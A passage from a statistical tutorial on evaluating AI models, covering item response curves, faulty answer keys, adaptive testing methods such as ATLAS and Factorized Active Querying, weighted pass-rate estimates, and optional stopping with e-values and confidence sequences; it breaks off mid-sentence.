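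A Bayesian version of METR's model could include the errors in human times by giving each task an unknown true length. METR has considered this but hasn't yet done it. Doing so would widen the posterior, but if the model kept the logistic shape, the posterior would still settle on the best-fitting logistic curve, even if the true relationship had a different shape.

### Few models and unusual abilities

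Most item response models estimate difficulty from AI models' results, so the precision of these estimates depends on how many different AI models have attempted each item. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) points out that asking one model the same question repeatedly may reduce noise but doesn't add respondents.

If the models' abilities are known and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the estimated difficulty of an average item has a standard error of about 0.40 with 30 models, 0.22 with 100 and 0.04 with 3,000. With 30 models, the 95% interval for the difficulty puts a new model of average ability's chance of passing between 31% and 69%. In practice, the abilities and discriminations are also unknown, which adds to the error.

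Takayama and Shimizu cite Jiang and colleagues, whose simulations, also from 2026, found that having too few models and non-normal abilities both hinder reliable estimates. Takayama and Shimizu's own simulations used between 25 and 1,000 models, but they drew abilities from a normal distribution and generated the answers from the same curve that they later fitted. These simulations can show how precision improves with more models, but not what happens when the assumptions fail. They also propose using the probability that a language model assigns to the correct option, when available, because it carries more information than a pass or a failure. When they combined MMLU results from two leaderboards, estimated abilities differed systematically between the two evaluation procedures, so a model's estimated ability partly reflects how it was tested.

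A normal prior is especially risky for a model far ahead of the others. If most abilities lie within two units of zero, an analyst might reasonably use a prior with a standard deviation of 1. If a new model then passes all three items in the earlier example, the analyst would predict a 29% chance that it passes the item of difficulty 2. If its true ability is 4, the actual chance is 88%. The prior fits the older models well, but the estimate for the new one is far too low, which could be serious if the items test a dangerous capability.

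Li and colleagues removed models below the 0.1st percentile so that the abilities in their sample were closer to normally distributed. They had more than 3,000 models, so they still had enough data after removing these. They report that the item parameters transferred reasonably well to newer models and to model families left out of the calibration.

Li and colleagues also checked how well three item response models fitted the data, using a statistic that compares predicted and observed results for items and pairs of items. Values below 0.05 indicate a good fit and values above 0.10 a poor one. Their own model scored between 0.04 and 0.07 on five benchmarks. MetaBench, a method that selects small subsets of benchmark items, scored between 0.04 and 0.14 and fitted poorly on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. TinyBenchmarks, another such method, scored between 364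 and 647. It estimates up to 15 separate abilities per model from only 395 models, which Li and colleagues consider too few. Scores that high probably mean the calculation broke down, so they aren't a useful measure of the size of TinyBenchmarks' prediction errors.

The comparison somewhat favours Li and colleagues' method, because they had already removed items that barely distinguished strong models from weak ones. A good average fit can also hide errors at the extremes, where there are few models or few items.

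### Faulty items

Suppose the model that passed all three items correctly answers a fourth, with a difficulty of −1, but the grader records a failure because the answer key is wrong. The maximum-likelihood estimate of its ability drops from infinity to 1.0. In METR's statistical model, by contrast, the slope is free to change, so failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower and can raise the 50% horizon. A few bad items can therefore make a strong model look weaker or stronger, depending on which parameters the analyst leaves free.

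Land and Bikel used a four-parameter model to find such items:

p = floor + (ceiling − floor) × logistic[discrimination × (ability − difficulty)].

The floor allows for lucky guesses, and the ceiling is the success rate of an arbitrarily strong model. For an ordinary item, the ceiling is close to 100%. If the answer key is wrong, stronger models match it less often, so the curve slopes downward. The two-parameter model tends to fit such an item with very high difficulty or low discrimination, so the error in the key can go unnoticed.

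They collected answers from 114 models to about 21,000 items. Holding the models' abilities fixed, they fitted each item twice, once with a ceiling of 100% and once with a ceiling of zero, and flagged the items that the zero ceiling fitted better. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong or debatable answer key, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong answer key.

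These percentages depend on GPT-5.4, which combined the judgements of several strong models to decide which answer keys were wrong. If those models make the same mistake, they could reject a correct key and appear to confirm the flag. A human expert should therefore check a flagged item before anyone deletes it. Deleting every item that strong models fail would also remove the hardest valid questions, which an evaluator needs to set an upper limit on ability.

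### Checks for errors at the ends

An evaluator can group items by difficulty and compare observed and predicted pass rates in each group. The easiest and hardest groups need to be checked separately, because errors there barely affect the average fit. For example, a curve that predicts 99.8% success on very short tasks implies about one failure in 500 runs. Twenty failures spread over many tasks would be strong evidence against the curve, but twenty failures on one task would suggest a fault in that task. A posterior predictive check can make the same comparison.

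Another check is to leave out some results and predict them from the rest. METR left out one task family at a time, because tasks in the same family can be very similar. The version with a common slope for all AI models made the best predictions, and it gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8.4 hours instead of 12. Several other versions, including METR's standard curve, did about equally well. But the held-out families covered the same range of lengths as the rest, so similar accuracy on them doesn't imply similar accuracy on longer tasks. A harder test would leave out all the longest tasks and predict their results from the shorter ones.

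It also helps to remove influential items and refit. When METR excluded the public tasks, about 15% of its suite, the 50% horizons of most of the recent models changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from a few machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate, so the drop mainly shows how strongly a few tasks can affect the horizon.

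None of these checks can validate a prediction for tasks longer than any in the suite. An evaluator would need about 60 independent tasks that each take a person 100 hours to have an 80% chance of rejecting the shallow curve for Opus 4.6 if the steep one were correct.

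## Choosing the next question from earlier answers

Difficulty curves can also help an evaluator decide which item to run next. A strong model will almost certainly pass an easy item, so running it adds little information. Choosing items based on earlier answers can let an evaluator avoid running most of them, but the share of passes then depends on which items were chosen as well as on the model.

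### Adaptive testing as a loop

Computerised adaptive testing comes from educational exams. It starts with a guess at the model's ability and repeats four steps:

1. Pick the item that is most informative at the current ability estimate.
2. Run the model on it and record a pass or a failure.
3. Update the ability estimate.
4. Stop if the estimate is precise enough or the budget has run out.

Fisher information is the usual measure of how informative an item is. In the two-parameter model, it equals discrimination² × p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a pass. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the items' total information. With a discrimination of 1, an item that the AI passes half the time has an information of 0.25, while an item two units easier or harder has only 0.105. Reducing the standard error to 0.3 therefore takes 45 items of the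 first kind or 106 of the second.

Suppose the evaluator starts with a normal prior on ability, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model passes an item of difficulty 0, which raises the posterior mean to 0.41. The next item has difficulty 0.41, and the model fails it. The posterior mean falls to 0.06, so the third item is easier.

As it goes on, an adaptive test settles on items that the model passes about half the time. In a long test, a model with an ability of −2 and one with an ability of 2 therefore get about the same raw score, because the stronger model gets harder items. The evaluator has to infer their abilities from the difficulty of the items they received. If guessing gives every model at least a 25% chance on each item, the most informative items are those with a 68% chance of a pass, but the two models' raw scores are still about the same.

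### Item savings and accuracy in ATLAS

Li and colleagues rank models by ability with an adaptive test called ATLAS. Their curves add a floor to the two-parameter model. At each step, ATLAS picks at random from the five most informative remaining items, so that it doesn't rely too heavily on one type of item. It runs at least 30 items, then stops once the standard error of the ability estimate is below a chosen limit or it has run 500 items.

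Li and colleagues estimated the item parameters from 90% of their models and tested ATLAS on the other 10% (between 386 and 521 models per benchmark). They compared each ability estimate with the estimate from the whole bank. They also estimated each model's pass rate on the whole bank by combining observed results with the curves' predictions for the items ATLAS had not run. The table compares the average absolute errors of ATLAS, with a standard-error limit of 0.1, with those from 100 randomly chosen items. Pass-rate errors are in percentage points.

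| Benchmark | Items run, of bank | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, random | Pass-rate error, ATLAS | Pass-rate error, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 of 1,045 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 of 627 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| HellaSwag | 41 of 5,600 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 70 of 1,306 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| ARC | 89 of 839 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

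On every benchmark, ATLAS estimated ability at least as accurately as random selection while using fewer items. Its advantage is much smaller for the pass rate, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, random items gave a clearly more accurate estimate. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, even 70 random items would probably have had an error of only about 3.1 points there. An adaptive test concentrates on the items that best reveal ability, which may not be the best items for estimating an average over the bank.

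Part of the pass-rate error seems to come from the shape of the curves. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the error was 5.0 points with 32 items and 4.8 with 70. Without the floor, it was 3.6 points with 51 items. On ARC, a set of science questions, removing the floor raised the error to 6.8 points, even though the test then used 135 items. An evaluator can't know in advance which version will suit a new benchmark, and the standard error used to decide when to stop the test doesn't include this uncertainty.

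That standard error can also understate the error in estimated ability. If errors are normally distributed with a standard error of 0.1, their average size should be about 0.08, but it was about twice that on three of the five benchmarks. Some of the gap comes from how the reference ability was estimated from the whole bank. When Li and colleagues switched to the posterior mean for this reference, the average error fell from 0.157 to 0.087 on HellaSwag, but only from 0.150 to 0.138 on GSM8K.

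The error is larger for models newer than those used to estimate the item parameters. When the parameters came from models released before May 2024, the average error on ARC for later models was 0.126 in ability and 4.4 points in pass rate.

### Correcting the raw pass rate

A simpler example shows how selection distorts the raw score. Suppose a model passes 90% of the items in the easy half of a bank and 10% of those in the hard half, so its bank pass rate is 50%. The testing software sends 80% of its queries to the hard half and draws items at random within each half. After 1,000 queries, the model will typically have passed about 180 of the 200 easy queries and 80 of the 800 hard ones, for a raw pass rate of about 26%.

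A Bayesian who starts from a uniform prior and ignores item type gets the posterior Beta(261, 741), with a mean of 26% and a 95% interval from about 23% to 29%. More queries would only narrow the interval around 26%. In the earlier example of 20 scenarios with ten variants each, the pooled posterior was too narrow but had the right centre. Here the centre is wrong too, because the mix of items queried no longer matches the mix in the bank.

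Inverse-probability weighting repairs the estimate. Each answer gets a weight equal to the item's chance of selection under uniform sampling divided by its actual chance. The software selects each easy item 0.4 times as often as uniform sampling would and each hard item 1.6 times as often, so the weights are 2.5 and 0.625. The estimate is

(180 × 2.5 + 80 × 0.625)/1,000 = (450 + 50)/1,000 = 50%.

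Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The Hájek estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of queries. The sum is also 1,000 here, but it usually varies from sample to sample, and dividing by it cancels some of the noise.

A Bayesian can get the same answer by giving each half its own pass rate. With uniform priors, the posteriors are Beta(181, 21) for easy items and Beta(81, 721) for hard ones. Their means are 89.6% and 10.1%, which average to 49.9%.

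| Method | Estimate | Standard error or posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 26% | 1.4 points |
| Beta posterior without item type | 26% | 1.4 points |
| Horvitz–Thompson | 50% | 3.0 points |
| Hájek | 50% | 2.0 points |
| Beta posterior for each item type | 49.9% | 1.2 points |

The weighted estimates are less precise because they use only the selection probabilities, while the last method also uses the fact that items of one type have similar results. If the evaluator had drawn all 1,000 items uniformly, the raw pass rate would have had a standard error of 1.6 points. Favouring hard items was a poor choice for this estimand because results vary equally within the two halves.

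### When a Bayesian can ignore how items were chosen

The probability of everything that happens in an adaptive test is a product with two factors for each query:

P(choosing this item, given earlier items and answers) × P(this answer, given the item and the pass rates).

If the choice of the next question depends only on recorded items, their known features and earlier answers, the probability of that choice does not depend on the unknown pass rates. This first factor of the likelihood is therefore constant and cancels when the posterior is rescaled, so the posterior for the two item types needs no weights. The Beta posterior without item type fails because its second factor, the probability of the answers, gives easy and hard items the same chance of a pass.

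Under the general condition Donald Rubin set out in 1976, a Bayesian may ignore how items were chosen only if the model includes everything the choice depended on and the prior treats the selection rule and the pass rates as independent. ATLAS meets this condition if its curves are right, because it chooses items using their parameters and the earlier answers, and the statistical model includes both.

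The condition fails if a human tester reads the model's answers and chooses the next prompt on a hunch that it will cause trouble. The hunch may depend on details of the answers that the analyst recorded only as passes or failures. Weighting doesn't help either, because nobody knows how likely the tester was to choose each prompt. Weighting would also fail for ATLAS, because items outside the top five at each step can't be selected. A pass rate reconstructed from ATLAS therefore depends on the curves.

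### The Robins–Ritov argument

Including everything that affected the choice is easy with two types of item, but much harder if the software uses thousands of features of each item's text. Robins and Ritov (1997), in *Toward a curse of dimensionality appropriate (CODA) asymptotic theory for semi-parametric models*, argue that methods based on the likelihood alone have serious problems in such cases. They write about studies with missing data, including randomised trials, but the argument also applies to question banks.

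Robins and Wasserman (2012), in *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner*, give a simplified version with 1,000 cases and 100,000 features per case. In an evaluation, this would mean flipping a biased coin to decide whether to run each item. The evaluator knows the probability of running each item, which is a complicated function of the item's features and never falls below some minimum. The pass rate may also depend on the features in any way, and the goal is to estimate its average.

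The known selection probabilities cancel from the likelihood, as before. The remaining likelihood depends only on the items the evaluator ran, so the results don't change the estimates for other items unless the prior connects them. Suppose a bank has 100,000 items, the evaluator runs 1,000 of them, and the model passes 200. If the evaluator drew the items uniformly, the bank pass rate is almost certainly near 20%. But with an independent uniform prior on each item's pass probability, the posterior mean of the bank pass rate is 49.9%, because the 99,000 items that weren't run keep their prior mean of 50%.

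A hierarchical model shares information across items and gives an estimate of about 20%. But if it treats all items as interchangeable and the software favoured hard ones, its estimate for the bank will be too low, as 26% was. The evaluator must then model how pass rates vary with the features. Splitting each of 20 features into high and low creates over a million combinations, so with 1,000 results, almost all of them would have no data.

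Robins and Ritov prove that no estimator can be uniformly consistent if it ignores the selection probabilities. An estimator is uniformly consistent if a single sample size is enough to bring its estimate close to the truth for every possible pattern of pass rates. An ordinary consistent estimator might need a million items for one pattern and a billion for another, so an evaluator who doesn't know the pattern couldn't tell whether the sample was large enough. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator is uniformly consistent. *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022) points out that this gives some hope that it will also behave well in finite samples.

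Robins and Wasserman give an interval that has at least the stated coverage for any pattern and any sample size. For 95% coverage, its half-width is

√[ln(40) / (2 × n × d²)],

where n is the number of candidate items and d is the smallest selection probability. With 1,000 candidates and a minimum probability of 0.5, the half-width is 8.6 points. With a minimum of 0.1 it is 43 points, which is nearly useless. The guarantee holds in both cases, but small selection probabilities make it expensive.

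### The Bayesian replies

The economist Christopher Sims defended the Bayesian approach. Robins and Wasserman describe three possible replies, the second of which they add themselves:

- Replace each result with its weighted value and fit a Bayesian model to those values. The posterior then mimics the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.
- Use a prior in which pass rates depend on the selection probabilities.
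- Assume that similar items have similar pass rates, so that results on tested items say something about untested ones.

Robins and Wasserman reject the assumption about similar items when there are many features, because it would have to be so strong that it would cause a large bias. They agree that the other two replies produce good estimates, but call them "frequentist pursuit" because their only purpose is to reproduce the frequentist answer. They also find it unnatural for the prior to depend on the selection probabilities, because once a Bayesian has asked the selection's designer for their beliefs about the pass rates, learning those probabilities should not change the prior.

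Adaptive evaluation software favours certain items because of how it predicts the AI model will do on them. A Bayesian can capture much of the relevant information by including these predictions in the statistical model, which is a natural step. In the example with two halves, even someone who had lost the item types could recover them by grouping items by selection probability. If the selection rule is complicated, the Bayesian still has to describe correctly how pass rates relate to the predictions, whereas the weighted estimator doesn't require this.

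Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, defend the Bayesian side by comparing errors. They examine one Bayesian estimator that groups cases into bins and smooths the results, and another that uses a hierarchical model. As with partial pooling, both have a small bias but a lower variance than Horvitz–Thompson. Their proof that the Bayesian estimates converge assumes that selection is unrelated to the cases' features or results, so it doesn't cover the situation Robins and Ritov argue about, where selection depends on the features.

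Datta and Polson also retell a story by the statistician Debabrata Basu about the danger of tiny selection probabilities. A circus owner plans to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing Sambo, an average elephant, and multiplying by 50. The circus statistician insists on random selection, with a 99% chance of choosing Sambo and a 1 in 4,900 chance for each of the others. If the draw picks Sambo, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the whole herd is 100/99 of Sambo's weight. If it picks Jumbo, the largest elephant, the estimate is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. Over many draws the estimates average to the true total, but each one is absurdly low or high. The Hájek estimator multiplies the chosen elephant's weight by 50, as the owner planned to do with Sambo's.

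### How Factorized Active Querying works

Factorized Active Querying (FAQ), a method by Wu and colleagues, combines a Bayesian model with a weighted estimator of the bank pass rate. The model helps choose questions and predicts their results, but the interval's validity doesn't depend on the model.

The Bayesian model describes each AI model by a list of abilities, u, and each question by a list of requirements, v. The predicted chance of a pass is the logistic function of u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …, so an AI model does well on questions that require what it is good at. Wu and colleagues fit these numbers to earlier AI models' results, then keep the questions' requirements fixed. A new AI model's abilities have a normal prior, with a mean and spread taken from the earlier AI models. After each answer, an approximate Bayesian update changes the estimated abilities in proportion to the difference between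 the result and the predicted chance of a pass.

Two scores determine which question is likely to come next. The first measures how much an answer would reduce the uncertainty about the bank pass rate under the Bayesian model. It has the most weight at the start, when the new model's abilities are uncertain. The second is √[p(1 − p)], where p is the predicted chance of a pass. Wu and colleagues prove that selecting questions in proportion to this second score minimises the variance of their estimator if the predictions are exact. A question with a 50% chance of a pass would come up about five times as often as one with a 99% chance. In the example with two halves, chances of 90% and 10% give equal scores, so the best rule would have split the queries evenly.

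The software uses the scores to set a selection probability q for every question. By default, it draws the questions for 5% of queries uniformly from the bank, so no question's probability falls below a twentieth of what it would be under uniform sampling.

Suppose the bank has N questions and the software selects question i. Let z be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and let p(i) be the prediction made before the answer. That query gives the estimate

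average prediction over the bank + [z − p(i)] / [N × q(i)].

The final estimate is the average of these values over all n queries. The second term's average over the possible selections is the true bank pass rate minus the average prediction, because each question's probability of selection cancels the q(i) in the denominator. Each query's estimate is therefore unbiased even if the predictions are bad. Prediction-powered inference corrects an AI judge in much the same way.

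In the example with two halves and 1,000 queries, predictions of 90% and 10% would reduce the standard error from 3.0 points with plain weighting to 1.2. Predicting 50% for every item would give a standard error of 2.0 points, and swapping the 90% and 10% would give 3.4. The estimate would be centred on 50% in all three cases, so a bad statistical model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

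### The interval and its conditions

The ordinary central limit theorem assumes independent results, but here each query is chosen using earlier answers. Wu and colleagues therefore use a version for martingales. The next query's estimate has an expected error of zero whatever the earlier answers were, so the running total of these errors is a martingale. In a large test, the average error is approximately normal if the average variance of the errors converges to a constant and no single error dominates the total.

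The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × σ/√n, with

σ² = average of {[z − p(i)] / [N × q(i)]}² − average of (W − average prediction)².

W is the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. The average prediction changes from query to query as the software updates its estimates of the new model's abilities. This formula also requires that the weighted predictions not vary too much.

The reserve of uniformly drawn questions limits how large the weights can get. Suppose the software could select a question with a hundredth of its uniform probability, giving it a weight of 100, and the model failed it despite a predicted 95% chance of passing. With 1,000 queries, that failure would lower the estimate by 9.5 percentage points. With the 5% reserve, the largest possible weight is 20, so the same failure would lower the estimate by at most 1.9 points.

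FAQ can also select the same question twice. Wu and colleagues tried setting the probability of selecting a used question again to zero without changing the formulas. The estimates were barely more accurate, and coverage fell substantially at moderate and large budgets because the software no longer selected questions with the probabilities in the formulas.

The guarantee of 95% coverage is approximate. Wu and colleagues calculated that, with 1,200 queries and the default reserve, a simple interval with guaranteed coverage at any sample size would extend 157 percentage points on either side of the estimate. This is wider than the entire range of possible pass rates, from 0% to 100%.

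### Tests on 4,400 models

Wu and colleagues tested FAQ on about 4,400 models and 21,600 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of results. They used the older half of the models as historical data and estimated the pass rates of the newer half. The questions were split into two banks, one with the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro and the other with 9,574 questions from five other benchmarks. They repeated the procedure 100 times for each new model, with question budgets from 2.5% to 25% of the bank.

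FAQ's effective sample size is the number of uniformly drawn questions that would give an equally narrow interval. With complete historical results, it was 4 to 5 times the number of questions FAQ used. On MMLU-Pro, for example, 1,500 queries gave an interval as narrow as about 7,500 uniform ones would. The intervals' coverage was close to 95%, falling short by less than one percentage point at the smallest budgets (about 240 and 300 queries). Coverage did not vary systematically with a model's release date or pass rate.

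The fivefold gain may overstate FAQ's advantage over uniform sampling. Wu and colleagues' formula for uniform sampling divides the passes by the planned number of questions, although the number actually asked varies by chance. For a model with a 50% pass rate, this doubles the variance compared with an ordinary average over a fixed number of random questions. If the reported gains are relative to that formula, a fivefold gain would be about 2.5-fold over the ordinary average. In a comparison that does not depend on the formula, FAQ's effective sample size was 1.8 to 2.4 times that of the best competing method, even though Wu and colleagues chose that method's settings after seeing the test results.

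The researchers also sorted the new models into quarters by how well FAQ could predict their answers before the first query. At a budget of 7.5% of the bank, FAQ's gain over uniform sampling was 5.4 in the best-predicted quarter and 2.6 in the worst. Coverage was between 94.6% and 94.8% in every quarter.

In another test, they removed 131 models in the Qwen2.5 family from the history and then estimated the pass rates of newer models in that family. The gains ranged from 2.5 to 3.6, and coverage stayed within 0.6 points of 95%. For a benchmark with no history at all, they predicted each question's requirements from similar MMLU-Pro questions, and the gain was at most 1.32.

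At large budgets, FAQ gave wider intervals than a related method that uses the same predictions but goes through the bank in a fixed order and decides at random whether to ask each question. FAQ's intervals were narrower at budgets below about 10% of the bank. One likely reason FAQ fell behind is that it repeats questions. Even under uniform selection, about one query in nine would be a repeat at a budget of 25% of the bank. FAQ also continued to concentrate on certain questions when further answers would add little information about the model's abilities, which left other questions with small probabilities and large weights. The best version of the related method asked questions with nearly equal probabilities at large budgets.

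These results support using FAQ when a developer tests many similar models on a large fixed bank and can run a few hundred queries on each. They don't show that its normal approximation works with 40 queries. With that few, an adaptive test like ATLAS can estimate ability if the evaluator trusts the curves. A uniform random sample with a Wilson interval is safer for estimating the bank pass rate. FAQ's interval also assumes that the evaluator fixes the number of queries in advance, so it doesn't account for stopping as soon as the result looks good.

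## Stopping when the result looks clear

Evaluators often watch results as they come in and stop once the answer seems clear. This can save many runs, but a Wilson interval or the interval from Factorized Active Querying is valid only if the evaluator fixed the number of tests in advance. A Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on how the evaluator planned to stop. Statisticians have argued for decades about whether this makes Bayesian methods safe with early stopping.

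### Two p-values from the same twelve runs

Suppose a model attempts 12 independent items, passing 9 and failing 3. The last item is one of the failures. The null hypothesis is that the model's pass rate θ is 50%, and the evaluator wants to know whether θ is higher.

If the evaluator planned 12 runs, the p-value is the chance of 9 or more passes in 12, which is 299/4,096, or 0.073. If the plan was to continue until the third failure, the p-value is the chance of at least 9 passes before that failure. This happens when the model fails at most twice in the first 11 runs, which has a probability of 67/2,048, or 0.033. At the 5% level, the evaluator would reject the null hypothesis under the second plan but not under the first.

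The probabilities of the observed result under the two plans are

220 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³ and 55 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³.

The constants differ because the third failure has to come last under the second plan, which leaves fewer possible orders. Neither constant depends on θ, so both cancel when a Bayesian normalizes the posterior. With a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(10, 4) under both plans, and the probability that θ is below 50% is 4.6%.

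Under the likelihood principle, two results with proportional likelihoods provide the same evidence about θ. The principle's supporters point out that the model did the same thing in both cases and that the evaluator's private intentions had no effect on it. A practical argument for the principle is that an outsider who receives the 12 results without a record of the plan can calculate the posterior but not the p-value.

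Frequentists reply that the stopping plan determines how often a procedure misleads people. An evaluator who keeps testing until the result looks good will report more false successes than one who tests a fixed number of items, even if the two sometimes collect identical data.

### The cost of repeated looks

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis if the evaluator checks the data once. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how this chance grows when the evaluator checks repeatedly as data accumulate, and *Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests* lists the error rates.

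| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false rejection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

Five tests on separate data would have a 23% chance of at least one false rejection. The chance is lower for five looks because each look includes the data from earlier ones. With unlimited looks, a false rejection is certain. The score gets closer to the true pass rate as results accumulate, but the gap between them, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating and eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

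If the evaluator schedules the looks in advance, a stricter threshold at each one can control the overall error rate. For five equally spaced looks, a method Stuart Pocock published in 1977 keeps that rate at 5% by using a threshold of about 1.6% at every look. The method doesn't cover an extra look that someone adds because the result is close.

With a Wald interval, stopping once the interval is narrow enough can be worse than stopping once a particular answer appears. Suppose an evaluator runs at least five items and stops when the 95% interval is at most 20 percentage points wide. A model with a true pass rate of 80% would usually need about 60 items. But it passes the first five 33% of the time, and the Wald interval then has zero width, so the evaluator stops and reports a pass rate of 100%. Coverage is therefore at most 67%. With a Wilson interval, a perfect record would end the test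 only after 16 items, and this model passes its first 16 only 3% of the time.

### Whether Bayesians can stop when they like

Ward Edwards and colleagues called stopping rules "irrelevant to data interpretation" in 1963, and Dennis Lindley had made a similar claim in 1957. *Optional stopping* (Rouder, 2014) defended this view with simulations written for psychologists.

Rouder compared a null hypothesis of no effect with an alternative in which the effect was 0.4 standard deviations. He simulated 20,000 experiments under each hypothesis and calculated the posterior odds for each one, starting from even prior odds. If the odds are calibrated, experiments that end with odds of 3.5 to 1 for the null should come from the null about 3.5 times as often as from the alternative. With ten observations per experiment, 3,072 of the experiments with those odds came from the null and 858 from the alternative,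 a ratio of 3.6. Rouder then let each experiment stop once the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or after 25 observations. The odds were still calibrated. They were also calibrated when the effect under the alternative varied according to a normal prior.

Suppose an evaluator starts with a uniform prior, checks the posterior after every item, and stops when the probability that the true pass rate θ is above 50% reaches 95%, or after 20 items. Four straight passes raise that probability to 96.9%, so testing stops. If 10,000 models had pass rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, about 2,000 would pass their first four items. About 1,940 of those would have true pass rates above 50%, which matches the posterior probability of 96.9%. Stopping there doesn't affect this share, because it doesn't change which models pass their first four items.

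This argument averages over models whose pass rates follow the prior. If a model's true pass rate is exactly 50%, the evaluator will reach 95% probability within 20 runs in 16.5% of evaluations. An evaluator who checked only once, after 20 runs, would reach it in 5.8% of evaluations. With no limit on the number of runs, the evaluator would be certain to reach 95% eventually.

de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, object that most Bayesians don't believe their priors literally. They choose a default or convenient prior and hope that the results remain reasonable when it is somewhat wrong. The researchers therefore simulated data at fixed values of the effect instead of drawing the effect from the prior. In one example, the average height of wheat was 1 metre with an old fertiliser and 1.3 metres with a new one. With a fixed sample size, the posterior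 odds were slightly miscalibrated. When sampling stopped at odds of 10 to 1 or after 25 observations, the reported odds were much further from the true ones, and they were too high on average when sampling stopped early.

Pass rates show the same pattern. Suppose half of all models have a true pass rate of 45% and the other half have 55%, but the evaluator still uses a uniform prior. If the evaluator checks once, after 20 runs, 86% of the models with at least a 95% posterior probability of a pass rate above one half do have a pass rate above one half. If the evaluator checks after every run and can stop early, the figure falls to 74%. The wrong prior causes some error by itself, and early stopping increases it.

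Default priors can be very unrealistic. The standard Bayesian t-test uses a Cauchy prior, which gives large effects a high probability. De Heide and Grünwald calculate that, for corn with an average height of 2 metres, such a prior could imply more than a 5% chance that a new fertiliser raises the average to 8 metres or more. Calibration averaged over that prior is of very little use to a farmer.

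Some default priors depend on the stopping rule. If the evaluator plans 12 runs, the Jeffreys prior for a pass rate θ is Beta(½, ½). If testing stops at the third failure, the Jeffreys prior is proportional to θ^(−½) × (1 − θ)^(−1), which is improper. After 9 passes and 3 failures, the posterior probability that θ is below 50% is 3.9% under the first plan and 2.5% under the second. Matching the Jeffreys prior to the stopping rule therefore violates the likelihood principle, as using p-values does.

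De Heide and Grünwald disagree with Rouder less than the papers' titles suggest. They accept that someone whose prior adequately represents their beliefs can stop testing whenever they like, and the version they published in 2020 has the milder title *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*. Rouder's result is useful to someone who tests many models and has good evidence about how their pass rates vary. Like average coverage, it is less useful to a developer deciding whether to release one model.

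### E-values and Ville's inequality

An e-value is a number calculated from the results. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the null.

You can think of an e-value as a gambler's wealth. Suppose the null hypothesis is that θ is 50%, and a gambler starts with $1. Before each run, the gambler bets half of the current wealth on a pass, at even odds. A pass multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a failure multiplies it by 0.5. If θ is 50%, the average multiplier is 1, so the expected wealth stays at $1. After 9 passes and 3 failures, the wealth is

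1.5⁹ × 0.5³ = $4.81.

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits the chance that a gambler in a fair game ever gets rich. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching $20. Quitting on reaching $20 can't make a fair game profitable, so a gambler who does this still has an expected final wealth of at most $1. If the gambler reached $20 more than 1/20 of the time, those wins alone would push the expected wealth above $1.

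An evaluator can therefore check the wealth after every run and reject the null hypothesis if the wealth ever reaches $20. The false rejection rate is at most 5% under any stopping rule. The wealth is $4.81 whether the evaluator planned 12 runs or planned to stop at the third failure, which is too little to reject the null in either case.

The gambler who bets half on a pass does best if θ is 75%. Someone who doesn't know θ can split the dollar among many gamblers with different strategies and add up their winnings. If the split follows a uniform distribution over θ, the total wealth after k passes in n runs is

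E = 1 / [(n + 1) × P(k passes in n runs, given the null)].

This is also the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the results under the alternative, averaged over a prior, divided by their probability under the null. Any Bayes factor against a simple null hypothesis, meaning one that gives every result a definite probability, is an e-value. The expected value under the null is a sum over all possible results, and each term is

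(probability under the null) × (probability under the alternative) / (probability under the null).

The null probabilities cancel, and the probabilities under the alternative add up to at most 1. So a Bayesian who rejects an exact null only when the Bayes factor reaches 20 has a frequentist guarantee of rejecting a true null at most 5% of the time, whatever prior the alternative uses.

For 9 passes and 3 failures, the uniform mixture gives an e-value of only 1.4. For the 5,100 correct answers out of 10,000 in the Jeffreys–Lindley example, it gives 0.09, although the p-value is below 5%. Someone who keeps testing a model that is only guessing, and checks the results often enough, is sure to find a p-value below 5% eventually, but has at most a 5% chance of ever finding an e-value of 20 or more.

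The guarantee doesn't apply to every Bayesian probability. The hypothesis "θ is at most 50%" includes many values of θ, and a Bayes factor that averages over them can have an expected value above 1 for some of them. That is why the evaluator with a uniform prior could claim 95% probability too often when θ was exactly 50%.

### A confidence sequence for a pass rate

A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each result, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) traces the idea to a 1967 paper by Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins.

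To build one for a pass rate, treat every possible θ as a null hypothesis and calculate the uniform-mixture e-value against it. Then keep the values of θ whose e-value is below 20. By the formula above, these are the values that satisfy

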